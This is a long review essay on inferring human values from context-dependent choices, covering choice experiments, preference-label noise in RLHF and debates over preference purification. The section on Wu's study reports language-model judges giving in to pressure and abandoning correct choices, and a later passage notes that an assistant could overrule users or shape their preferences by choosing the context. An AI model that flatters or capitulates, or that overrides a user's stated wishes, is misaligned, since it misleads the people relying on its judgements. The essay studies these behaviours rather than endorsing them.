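A person who knows what she wants and plans well may still overlook something an observer takes for granted. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes the person understands what the lane is for might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

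Their main example is Alice, who prefers a bakery's coffee to a fast-food restaurant's. The bakery is in a courtyard, which she could reach by cutting through an unlocked building. She doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. A program that assumes she knows about every route will infer that she prefers the restaurant.

To avoid this mistake, the program considers combinations of a reward function and a *construal*, which is a simplified view of the task. Alice might prefer the bakery or the restaurant, and she might or might not know about unlocked buildings. The program predicts her likely route under each combination, then uses her actual route to update the combinations' probabilities.

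Rane and colleagues tested this in mazes with two goals and some easily overlooked gaps in the walls. In the hardest case, a simulated walker preferred the pink goal but didn't notice the gaps, so she reached it in only one of three mazes. The standard program confidently inferred that she preferred the yellow goal. The program that allowed for both construals correctly inferred that she preferred the pink one, because she went there in the one maze where she didn't need a gap. This inference required observations from several contexts, including one where overlooking the gaps made no difference.

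The researchers then asked 100 people to judge the same routes. In the hardest case, 70% identified the walker's preference correctly, compared with at least 98% in the other three. People's average judgements correlated at 0.970 with the program that accounted for construals and at 0.757 with the standard one, but each correlation rests on only four cases. The researchers also told participants that a walker always goes to her preferred goal if she thinks she can reach it, which is an assumption about her planning that a program normally has to get from another source.

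Rane and colleagues also take from a 2021 paper by Viano and colleagues a limit on how much a program can lose by ignoring construals:

difference in performance ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² × largest reward × mismatch.

Here each step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by γ, and the mismatch measures how far the person's beliefs about the effects of her actions are from the truth. The first term is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. The potential loss therefore grows quickly as distant rewards count for more, though this is a worst case, not a typical one.

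The same method could allow for a shopper who thinks about savings as percentages, but only if the developer had put "counts dollars" and "counts percentages" on the list of construals. For the mazes, the researchers wrote a list of just two construals by hand, and they say that such a simple list would be inadequate in the real world.

Another approach assumes that the person learns from the surrounding options. In *Implications of Human Irrationality for Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chang and Howes (2020) model choice in context as a decision under uncertainty, where the chooser cannot directly see what the options are worth and gains information by comparing them. They show that an artificial learner can benefit from such comparisons, even though its choices then depend on seemingly irrelevant options. This builds on Howes and colleagues' explanation of decoys.

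Chen, Chang and Howes wanted to improve the design of machines, but a program that infers people's values could use their model as its planner. If someone switched between two gambles when a third appeared, the program could infer that the two were worth nearly the same to her, so a little extra evidence was enough to change her choice. It would not have to conclude that her values had changed. To make this inference, the program would need to know how imprecise her calculations are and what she takes the third gamble to be evidence of. The model would not help with the range-adapted participant, because her reversal appears when only two symbols are on the screen.

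### Learning from examples with known rewards

*Supervised Reward Inference* learns from behaviour with known rewards instead of modelling the planner. One neural network learns to summarise a person's behaviour in a task, and another uses that summary to predict how rewarding a situation would be for her. The training data include many tasks, each with recorded behaviour and some situations labelled with their true rewards.

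The tests used a simulated robot arm. In one, the arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the demonstrations only showed it reaching towards the goal without touching the object. After training on 1,280 tasks, the program inferred a reward function from these gestures alone. A robot trained on that reward function covered about 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Robots trained to imitate the gestures ended up no closer to the goal than they started.

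The method works well for behaviour that is consistently wrong, such as always reaching for a point displaced from the goal, because the program can learn to reverse the error. The paper includes a general theorem that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the inferred reward approaches the average of all the rewards that could have produced the behaviour, weighted by how probable each one is.

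That average can still be a poor guide to any one person. Suppose everyone in the training data adapts fully to the range and picks the better symbol 80% of the time. In half of the pairs the symbols differ by 5 cents, and in the other half by 50. A program that is given only the choices cannot distinguish the two kinds of pair, so it will estimate a difference of 27.5 cents for every pair. If it is also given the payoffs that people saw while learning, it can work out the right correction, but then it hardly needs their choices to estimate what the symbols pay.

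The theorem also requires the new behaviour to be of the same kind as that in the training data. In Bavard and colleagues' experiments, people relied more on relative value in the version that sometimes showed them the outcomes of both symbols. A program trained on people who saw only the outcome of their own choice might therefore correct too little when applied to people who saw both.

All the demonstrations in the robot tests were simulated, and the method sometimes needed many of them. With 80 training tasks and 100 labelled situations in each, robots covered half the distance to the goal in a simple reaching task and almost none in the harder task. When the labelled situations left gaps, the program sometimes inferred rewards that a robot could exploit without reaching the goal. Researchers can label a simulated robot's rewards automatically, but for most human decisions they would have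 to know what people value before they could collect the training data.

### What hesitation reveals

People usually take longer to choose between options that they value almost equally. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use this to get more information out of each comparison. They assume a *drift-diffusion* process, in which evidence for one option over the other builds up at a rate equal to the difference in their value, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold and the person decides. If we count a choice of the first option as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, then with a suitable choice of units

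difference in value = ½ × average choice / average response time.

For example, someone who picks the first option 80% of the time has an average choice of 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. If her average response time is 0.216 units, the formula gives a difference of 1.39, the same as the Bradley–Terry model gives from her choices alone.

Sun and colleagues' program takes a few of a new person's choices and response times as examples and predicts that person's other choices without further training. They tested it on 42 people choosing between pairs of foods, where each person would receive one food at random from the pair they chose. For people who were not in the training data, accuracy with 16 examples was 63.1% using choices alone and 70.5% using response times as well. With four examples, adding response times raised accuracy only from 58.1% to 60.5%. The prediction task was easier because each person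 had already rated every food.

Sun and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that choices alone are fundamentally insufficient for adapting to a new person. Their proof covers only a simplified, single-layer version of the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. In their own model of choice, the difference in value between options determines how often a person picks each one, so a more flexible program could recover that difference from enough repeated choices. Response times help mainly when there are few choices to learn from. But they are often hard to collect, and the formula needs averages, which Sun and colleagues obtain in their theory by pooling people who share the same values.

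Response times would help with the euro example only if the participant were making up for a weak preference by thinking longer. If she picked the better 10-cent symbol 80% of the time that way, her slow responses would lead the program to infer a smaller difference. But if she has rescaled the payoffs, the better symbol looks as superior to its partner in the 10-cent pair as in the €1 pair, and she should be equally quick in both. The formula would then measure the strength of her preference after rescaling and reproduce the original error.

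### The euro example with a range-adapting model

A more direct repair is to put range adaptation into the planner. The program then assumes that the participant values money consistently but compares symbols by their range-adapted values, which are their positions between the worst outcome in their original pair (0) and the best (1). It also assumes that the log odds of her choosing one symbol over another equal a reliability number, κ, times the difference in their positions. The program also needs the worst and best outcomes in each pair, which here are nothing and €1 in one pair and nothing and 10 cents in the other.

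As before, the program is given the payoffs of the €1 symbols. They are at positions 0.75 and 0.25, and she picks the better one 80% of the time, so κ is 1.386 / 0.5, or 2.77. She also picks the better 10-cent symbol 80% of the time, so those two symbols must also be 0.5 apart. Half of a 10-cent range is 5 cents, which is the correct difference.

The program has to estimate κ again for choices between pairs, because she is less reliable when she has to recall both contexts. Suppose it tests her again on the two €1 symbols at this stage, and she picks the better one 65% of the time, so κ is 0.619 / 0.5, or 1.24. She also picks the better 10-cent symbol over the worse €1 symbol 65% of the time, so the 10-cent symbol must be 0.5 higher on the scale, at position 0.75. In a 10-cent range, that is worth 7.5 cents. The program can then calculate that the worse €1 symbol is worth 17.5 cents more,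 even though she usually rejects it.

The table compares these estimates with the Boltzmann model's and shows what happens if the program gets the range of the 10-cent pair wrong by a factor of two.

| | Better 10-cent symbol minus worse 10-cent symbol | Better 10-cent symbol minus worse €1 symbol |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 5 cents | −17.5 cents |
| Boltzmann model | 50 cents | 22 cents |
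| Range-adapting model, correct range | 5 cents | −17.5 cents |
| Range-adapting model, range doubled | 10 cents | −10 cents |
| Range-adapting model, range halved | 2.5 cents | −21 cents |

Doubling the range doubles the estimated difference within the pair, a much smaller error than the Boltzmann model's tenfold one. The two symbols in the last column stay in the right order, but only because their true values differ by more than a factor of two. If the small prize had been 20 cents instead of 10, the better symbol would pay 15 cents on average. A program that doubled the range would value it at 30 cents and wrongly rank it above the 25-cent symbol.

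The program could never detect such a mistake from her choices. If we double the range of a pair and the payoffs of both symbols in it, their positions stay the same, so the model predicts the same choices. The program has to learn the range from another source. That is easy when an experimenter sets the prizes. Knowing the range even makes her choice between the pairs almost unnecessary here, because a symbol that never pays more than 10 cents can't be worth 25. For phones or medical treatments, the range would be the difference in value to her between the worst and best options she had in mind, which depends on the values the program is trying to find out.

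The program also needs an accurate estimate of how far she adapts. If her valuations are an equal mixture of relative and absolute value, roughly what Bavard and colleagues estimated on average, she would pick the better 10-cent symbol about 68% of the time, and a program that assumed full adaptation would infer a difference of 2.75 cents. For someone who doesn't adapt at all, it would infer half a cent, which is also a tenfold error, but in the opposite direction from the Boltzmann model's. If people instead prefer the 10-cent symbol out of habit, the program should correct for how often they have chosen it, not for the range.

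### Replicating the psychology first

How far people adapt, and whether they do it by rescaling or from habit, are questions for psychology. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, proposed systematically identifying and replicating the most important findings about human values in neuropsychology and related fields before anyone uses them to design AI systems.

A developer who builds a bias into the planner needs good evidence for it, because the program will then correct people's choices for that bias. If the bias is real, the correction helps the program serve them better, but if not, the program overrides what they want. The attraction effect would currently be a poor candidate because attempts to reproduce it have had mixed results. The preference for symbols that did well in their original pairs has much better support, though mostly from similar tasks with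 small sums of money.

Replications would have to measure the size of an effect as well as confirm that it exists, because the range-adapting model goes wrong if it assumes too much or too little adaptation. The size may also change with time and place. Li and Feldman found far fewer people willing to drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a calculator than Tversky and Kahneman had in 1981, so a shopping assistant built on the original figure would recommend a drive that most of its users don't think is worthwhile.

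## Do the human judgements used to train language models depend on context?

The people whose judgements are used to train language models compare two pieces of text that they may never see again, while participants in the laboratory experiments chose between familiar symbols for small sums of money. Context could affect judgements of text in similar ways, but the laboratory results don't establish that it does, or by how much.

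### How one label comes about

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes each step in collecting such labels to find out whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on personal information about them. Participants supplied about 100 questions they had recently asked ChatGPT. For each question, the researchers had one of three language models, chosen at random, write two answers, one using stored facts about the participant and one without them. Another program kept the 15 pairs in which the stored facts made the most difference. Each participant then saw her own questions with the two answers side by side, labelled A and B, and marked on a five-point scale which she would rather receive. The instructions asked for her overall preference and did not suggest that a more personal answer was better.

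Context can affect these judgements at nearly every step, but the usual training formula includes none of it. The participant wrote the question, so whatever led her to ask it may also affect which answer she likes. How good an answer looks may depend on the one it is compared with. Her choice may also depend on which side of the screen each answer appears on, how the instructions are worded, and which pairs she judged just before.

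Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

We would expect a rate of 68% from someone with fixed values who, by random mistake, picks the answer she values less 20% of the time. She would pick the answer she values more on both occasions 64% of the time and the other answer on both occasions 4% of the time, for a total of 68%. (This ignores people who said "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change.) So unstable labels alone are not evidence that context affects people's judgements.

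### Swapped choices

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when someone swaps their choice for the opposite one. Psychologists call the failure to notice *choice blindness*. In the original choice blindness experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and detected only 13% of the swaps.

Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of preference labels from the AI company Anthropic. For ten of the pairs, once the participant had chosen, Wu showed her a single answer on a new page, told her she had selected it, and asked her to explain why. Four of the ten pages showed the answer she had rejected. The pages didn't label the answer as A or B, and she couldn't look back at the pair.

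People noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 participants noticed none. Language models sorted the written explanations, with some checking by hand:

| What the explanation was like | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the original choice | 69 | 34.5% |
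| Too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

One participant chose an answer that explained Lucifer's name "morning star" by referring to the planet Venus. She then saw the answer she had rejected, which said that Lucifer was itself a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

The 42 explanations of this kind are the best evidence that people make up reasons on the spot from whatever is in front of them. But people made their choices before the swap, and ordinary annotation would already have recorded those choices. The 91% of swaps that went unnoticed is therefore not an error rate for labels. It also doesn't show whether people would make the same choices again, which Wu lists as a question for future work.

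The 69 explanations that fitted the original choice suggest the opposite, because these people apparently remembered what they had liked about the first answer and so had probably chosen it for a reason. The vague explanations could easily come from inattention. Wu reports that explanations after unnoticed swaps were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write, but people may have been equally careless about both. Participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%, so either many of the pairs were similar in quality or many people weren't reading carefully.

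Some people may have noticed a swap and said nothing. Nine participants raised no objection during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards.

Two additions to the experiment would help to separate these possibilities. If some pairs contained one obviously bad answer, attentive people should object when it is presented as their choice. And if people judged the swapped pairs again later, those whose preferences had really changed should pick the answer they had been led to defend. Wu cites earlier work in which swapped choices between faces carried over into later choices.

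Using language models as judges may not avoid these problems. Wu asked 15 models to choose between answers and give reasons, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. The models had an advantage over the human participants because their earlier replies were still in their input. When Wu asked for only a choice, without reasons, four models became significantly more likely to accept the false report, including DeepSeek-R1, whose acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

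Open pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly told the models what they had chosen, but added that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the 13 models that received this test in its intended form, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time, so a model can abandon its choice immediately even when correctly told what it was.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

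Wu also estimated how much damage unreliable labels would do, by training reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing a random share of its labels. Reward models are usually tested on how often they give the higher score to the answer people preferred, in pairs they have not seen. This accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10% of the labels, and by 4.5 points at 30%. But the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. For the smaller of two models, it halved when 16% of the labels were reversed, and for the larger, when 33% were.

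The two measures differ because random label reversals can shrink the gap between two answers' scores without changing their order. In the Bradley–Terry model, an answer that people prefer 80% of the time should score 1.39 more than its rival. Reversing a fifth of the labels at random leaves 68% in favour of the better answer, which cuts its lead to 0.75 but hardly changes accuracy. With enough data, random reversals put the worse answer ahead only if they affect more than half of the labels.

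Wu tested whether the damage affects the answers a system gives by generating 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and having each reward model pick the best. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers. On that model's scale, selection improved the answers by 0.335 when the labels were intact and by almost nothing when half were reversed. Yet even the reward model trained on half-reversed labels gave its own selections higher scores when it had more answers to choose from.

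That rise is inevitable, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first eight, even if the scores are meaningless. But it shows why a developer shouldn't judge a selection by the scores used to make it.

Random reversals imitate context effects poorly, because context may push labels in the same direction each time. Wu came closer to imitating these effects by reversing the 30% of labels for which the two answers' scores gave the least support. The smaller model then disagreed with its uncorrupted version about 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the most support. However, reversing every close label makes more labels wrong than uncertain people would, since they would get about half of them right by guessing.

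### When the same answer scores 10, 50 and 100

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should check whether labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them. It draws on sixty years of survey research. When pollsters asked people the same political questions months apart, many gave almost unrelated answers, apparently because they had no opinion but answered anyway. The paper calls such responses *non-attitudes*.

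A judgement collected to train a language model may reflect a genuine preference, a preference the person constructed on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind, an error caused by the task, or a non-attitude, meaning that the person had no real opinion to report. Only genuine preferences are ready to use for training. Developers should discard non-attitudes, ask better questions when people are constructing their preferences, and fix confusing tasks.

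Most preference datasets can't show which kind of response they contain, because the same person rarely judges the same thing twice. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore used two datasets that contain repeated or very similar items. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, they found 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these pairs. In 44 cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

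Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, largely according to what the answers were about. They reasoned that a greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about. But the scores might also depend on what else the person read. If the greeting appeared among worse answers on one day and better ones on another, range adaptation could produce the same scores. To tell these explanations apart, we would need a record of the other answers the person saw.

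In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, 71% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, but 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

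More consistent raters judged the requests more harmful, by 13 points on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests. They conclude that inconsistent raters lean towards leniency, so their inconsistencies do not cancel out.

Part of this link may come from how they measured consistency. If someone rates almost everything above 85, her ratings can't differ by 15 points, so she counts as consistent however carelessly she rates. Removing inconsistent raters could therefore remove lenient people as well as careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

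Ghafouri and colleagues reject inattention as the main explanation, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and content. This rules out people clicking at random throughout, but it is weaker evidence against people reading carefully when a question interests them and skimming a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another, so we can't infer from these inconsistent ratings how often ordinary comparisons go wrong.

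### Order, wording and neighbouring answers

Other studies have varied or recorded particular parts of the context, and the effects on people range from slight to substantial.

In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of language models as judges, the models kept their verdicts in only 64.8% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places. People were more consistent in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026). When they rated some pairs of answers again in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. But that is a fairly generous margin, and they were rating how similar the answers were rather than which they preferred. Order seems to matter more when people can't see both answers together. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that when people heard answers one after the other, the order affected their ratings (a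 recency effect).

Rewording the instructions given to human raters had a modest effect in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). Ten people rated examples under differently worded instructions, and their agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper also cites an earlier study in which rewording the guidelines lowered agreement from 0.81 to 0.72, although the raters had confirmed that both versions described the same task.

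Asking a different question can have a larger effect. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid, where it lost a point for each move and gained points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. One clip might earn more points while the other showed better decisions. Training people to focus on either the points or the quality of the decisions changed which clips they preferred, and in some cases changing only the question did too. The game's rules fixed the value of each outcome, so people gave different labels even though the values were the same. This is strong evidence that the way researchers ask for preferences affects what they record, but it comes from a game, not from judgements of text.

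Annotators' judgements also depend on the items they have just seen. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) found clear evidence of this in the labels and ratings of three datasets. A poor item could either raise or lower the score of the next one. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported that after scoring several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to rate the following texts as less subjective than they otherwise would have.

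*SAM Audio* (2025) reports the closest parallel to the experiments with symbols. People rating the output of audio systems gave an output a lower score when it appeared beside a better one. The researchers therefore relied more on comparisons than on scores. This avoids the problem of shifting scores, but how often an output wins still depends on the outputs it is compared with.

### Shifting values, different tastes or missing information

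Labels for the same pair can conflict because people have different tastes, or because each person is unsure and might answer differently the next day. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average. With only one judgement from each expert on each pair, we can't tell which explanation accounts for the disagreements.

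Raters can also appear to disagree because the dataset leaves out information. Suppose half of them judged how helpful two answers were and the other half how harmless, but the dataset doesn't record who did which. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024) call any influence on preferences that the reward model can't observe *hidden context*. They found, according to *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025), that averaging over hidden context amounts to ranking answers by the Borda count, which can go against the majority.

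"Context" has a broader meaning here than in the experiments with symbols. Hidden context can include a rater's profession or goal, which may stay the same while she works.

Suppose that people's labels for one pair of answers split evenly. The table shows what would happen in four cases, each with only one cause.

| Cause of the even split | Same person judges again after similar items | Same person judges again after different items | People with the same instructions |
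|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone finds the answers equally good | Often changes her choice | Changes it equally often | Still split |
| Each person's valuation shifts with the items before | Keeps her choice | Changes it in a predictable direction | Still split |
| People have different tastes | Keeps her choice | Keeps her choice | Still split |
| People had different instructions, which the record omits | Keeps her choice | Keeps her choice | Agree |

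Researchers therefore need to have raters judge the same items more than once, and it helps to do this both with and without a change of context. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters agreed only moderately about how similar two answers were, yet each gave nearly the same ratings when they saw a pair again. Most of the disagreement therefore probably came from differences between raters rather than from inconsistency in each rater's judgements.

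Repeated judgements don't help when nobody recorded the influence in question. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) hypothesises that people who spend a long time judging distressing material may increasingly prefer answers that offer unconditional emotional validation. Testing this would require records of what each rater had seen and for how long, and the paper describes those records as proprietary.

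### Who sees which prompt

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the collection of preferences as a medical trial, in which the prompt and its two answers are the treatment and the rater's choice is the outcome. A trial can mislead if the people who receive one treatment already differ from those who receive another. The same problem can arise when raters write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask more specialised questions, get answers full of jargon and may prefer such answers. A reward model trained on their choices could wrongly learn that jargon suits anyone who asks a specialised question, rather than experts in particular. In causal inference, the rater's expertise is called a *confounder* because it affects both what she judges and how she judges it.

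Assigning prompts to people at random removes this link. Recording their expertise also helps, if experts and beginners both judge each kind of answer. If beginners never see specialised answers, nobody can tell from the data how they would judge them.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar demonstrated the problem using the HH-RLHF dataset, in which some prompts come with judgements of helpfulness and others with judgements of harmlessness. They used an expanded version with artificial labels to test each goal on both kinds of prompt. When each goal appeared with only one kind of prompt during training, their reward models were right just under 55% of the time on the other kind. Accuracy rose as the training data mixed goals and prompts more freely. The raters' goals were known in this experiment, but a developer would ordinarily have to infer them.

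Random assignment can show which of two answers people prefer in that comparison, but turning the result into a score for each answer also requires assuming that an answer's value doesn't depend on the answer it is compared with. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the usual assumption could fail even because of where the answers appear on the screen, if people systematically value the one on the left more.

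Randomising the context is also different from measuring its effect. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studied advertisements in chatbot answers, had people compare four versions of each answer in all six pairings. It randomised which version appeared on the left and shuffled the task order. This stops position from consistently favouring one version. To find out whether position matters, however, researchers have to record it and compare the labels that the same pair receives in different positions.

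### Is there range adaptation in these labels?

None of these studies shows range adaptation in the preference labels used to train language models. The idea that it occurs there is still an inference from laboratory tasks. The audio ratings are consistent with this idea, but people might score an output lower beside a better one just because they use the rating scale differently, without changing which output they prefer.

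*Same Words, Different Judgments* also provides some evidence that people do not adapt completely to each pair of answers. Complete adaptation would make them equally reliable however much better one answer was. However, a single person's rating matched the panel's favourite on 76–78% of prompts when language models had rated the answers furthest apart, but on only 49–52% when the models had rated them closest together. People were therefore sensitive to the size of the difference, although partial adaptation could still distort how large it seemed.

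The laboratory tasks also differ from annotation in ways that make it risky to apply their results to raters. Participants in a transfer test have to recall the value of symbols they have chosen many times. A rater usually has both answers in front of her and has seen neither before, so she has no learned value to recall and no habit of choosing either one. If earlier answers affect her, they probably do so by changing her standard for a good answer.

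A version of the transfer test could check this. Researchers would take two middling answers to the same prompt and have one group rate the first among poor answers and the second among excellent ones, in separate sessions. A second group would do the reverse. Both groups would then compare the two middling answers with no other answers shown. If the answers have fixed values, the groups should prefer the first answer equally often. Under range adaptation, each group should favour the answer it rated among poor ones. Because raters would be assigned to groups at random, inattention could hide this difference but not produce it.

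## When choices conflict across contexts, which of them show what a person values?

If the two groups of raters disagreed about the middling answers, the developer would know that context had changed people's judgements, but not which group's judgements to use for training. The experiments with symbols raise the same problem in a simpler form, because we know what each option pays.

Suppose a participant again picks the symbol with a 75% chance of 10 cents over the one with a 25% chance of €1. The experimenter then writes out the prizes and chances for the same two gambles, and the participant picks the €1 gamble. An assistant choosing for her has to decide which choice to follow.

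On average, people do reverse their choices like this. *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* (Anlló, Bavard and colleagues, 2023), an early report of the study in 11 countries, compared the two kinds of choice in 561 people, using prizes of 10 points and 1 point. The table shows how often people chose the gamble with the higher average payoff.

| Higher-paying gamble | Lower-paying gamble | Chose the higher from experience | Chose the higher in writing |
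|---|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of 10 points | 25% chance of 1 point | 70% | 90% |
| 75% chance of 10 points | 75% chance of 1 point | 56% | 90% |
| 25% chance of 10 points | 75% chance of 1 point | 33% | 60% |

These group averages don't show how many individuals reversed their choices. Everyone also made the written choices last, so practice may have helped. But the pattern held among the 437 people who never missed an obvious written choice, so carelessness doesn't explain it.

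### Values underneath, with errors on top

Many economists would say that the participant has one stable set of preferences and that context adds errors to her choices. Economists who "purify" preferences in this way treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to think and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe and criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

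The best argument for this approach is that some choices are plainly mistakes. Energy companies sell the same product at different tariffs, and when the tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to pick the cheapest, though they would presumably rather pay less.

Purification is also useful when nobody can ask the person what they prefer. Infante and colleagues describe a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose fitting a model to those answers to estimate how much the patient distorts probabilities and how much more heavily she weighs losses than gains. The doctor then sets both estimates to their unbiased values and chooses the treatment that ranks highest under the corrected model. A program with a range-adapting planner would likewise undo the participant's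 rescaling and choose the €1 gamble.

The main objection is that removing a person's errors may not leave a single answer. In one experiment, people who had received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, but people choosing between a mug and money valued it at only $3.12. Being given the mug first hardly seems a good reason to value it more than twice as highly. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

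Infante and colleagues develop the point with the example of Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but knows everything relevant, reasons perfectly and has complete self-control. If the pleasure of cake and the health benefits of fruit don't settle which is better for him, SuperReasoner still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. So his choices can depend on context even though he makes no errors.

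Infante and colleagues conclude that purification relies on an imaginary "inner rational agent", trapped inside a shell of human psychology, whose consistent preferences nobody has explained. Even the philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of purification they criticise, denies that sound reasoning must rank every pair of options. (In a later reply to him, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *On the Econ within*, acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking.)

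*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, roughly reasoning well, from structural rationality, roughly having preferences that fit together. It argues that an economist can appeal to structural rationality without assuming that an inner agent exists. This answers the complaint about psychology, but coherence alone can't determine the price of the mug, because a person would be coherent whether they valued it at $3 in both situations or at $7 in both.

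Infante and colleagues would accept a more modest version, which they call *regularisation*. The doctor may adjust the patient's answers to fit a workable model, as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted. The distinction would matter to an assistant whose user objects to its choice. A developer that thinks it has found the user's true preferences has a reason to overrule her, but if it has only adjusted her answers to fit a model, her objection is new evidence.

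### No values underneath

Vlaev doubts that the participant has a real preference to find. He argues from the limits of attention and memory, comparing the mind to a large library in which we can look at only a few books at a time. Someone facing a shelf of cameras has to build a preference from whatever she notices and remembers, because she can't look up a stored value for each one. A different display would bring different considerations to mind.

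If people also can't represent absolute magnitudes, as he claims, they can only compare the options. They may rank fish above salad without knowing by how much, and the ranking may reverse when the menu changes. This can happen even when they know exactly what each option is and have plenty of time to think.

People can still look consistent. If a price rises while everything else stays the same, they notice and respond sensibly, as someone with fixed values would. Vlaev argues that this consistency shows only that people keep their choices coherent while the context lasts.

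In experiments that the psychologist Paul Slovic began with Sarah Lichtenstein in the early 1970s, many people chose a gamble with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a larger prize, but put a higher price on the second. Slovic drew a related conclusion, that people often work out their preferences as they answer (*constructed preferences*), so the form of the question affects the result. The participant's two gambles have the same structure as those in the experiments.

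An experiment on the *compromise effect*, people's tendency to favour a middle option over extreme ones, also supports Vlaev. The effect became weaker when people were hurried, whereas it should have become stronger if it came from saving effort. Thinking for longer seems to have drawn people's attention to how the options compared. More time to reflect therefore won't always make a person's choice independent of its context.

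Vlaev also doubts that a ranking across all contexts makes sense. We would have to describe every choice in terms that don't depend on context before we could say that two choices conflict, and he thinks this may be impossible. Even to check whether "it is raining" contradicts "it is not raining", we have to know when and where each statement applied, and whether the speaker was contrasting rain with dry weather or with sleet. A complete ranking would also have to cover novels the person hasn't read and foods she hasn't tasted.

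If Vlaev is right, the participant prefers the 10-cent gamble when she chooses between symbols and the €1 gamble when she reads the amounts, and neither choice is a mistake about some deeper preference. A program should then record each preference together with its context. It could help her in familiar situations but would have little evidence of what she prefers in a new one. It would also need a rule about who sets the context, because an assistant that decides whether to display symbols or amounts can decide which gamble she prefers.

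### Do a few cents support so broad a conclusion?

In Anlló and colleagues' experiment, a point was worth a little under half a cent, so the better of the two conflicting gambles paid only about 0.8 cents more on average. People picked the worse one 67% of the time, which is too often for the preference to be an accident. But choices over such small sums are weak evidence that people have no stable values about their homes, health or friends.

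Choices can also be inconsistent when the sums are large, at least when they are hypothetical. The statistician Leonard Savage considered two choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. In the first, Savage preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with an 89% chance of $500,000, a 10% chance of $2.5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, he preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. These preferences violated the theory of rational choice that he defended.

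All these cases involve a difficult trade-off, between prize and probability or between a mug and money. They are good evidence that people lack exact, stable exchange rates between such things, but much weaker evidence that people have no preferences that hold across contexts. Even in the 11-country experiment, when the amounts were in writing, participants chose a 75% chance of 10 points over a 75% chance of 1 point 90% of the time.

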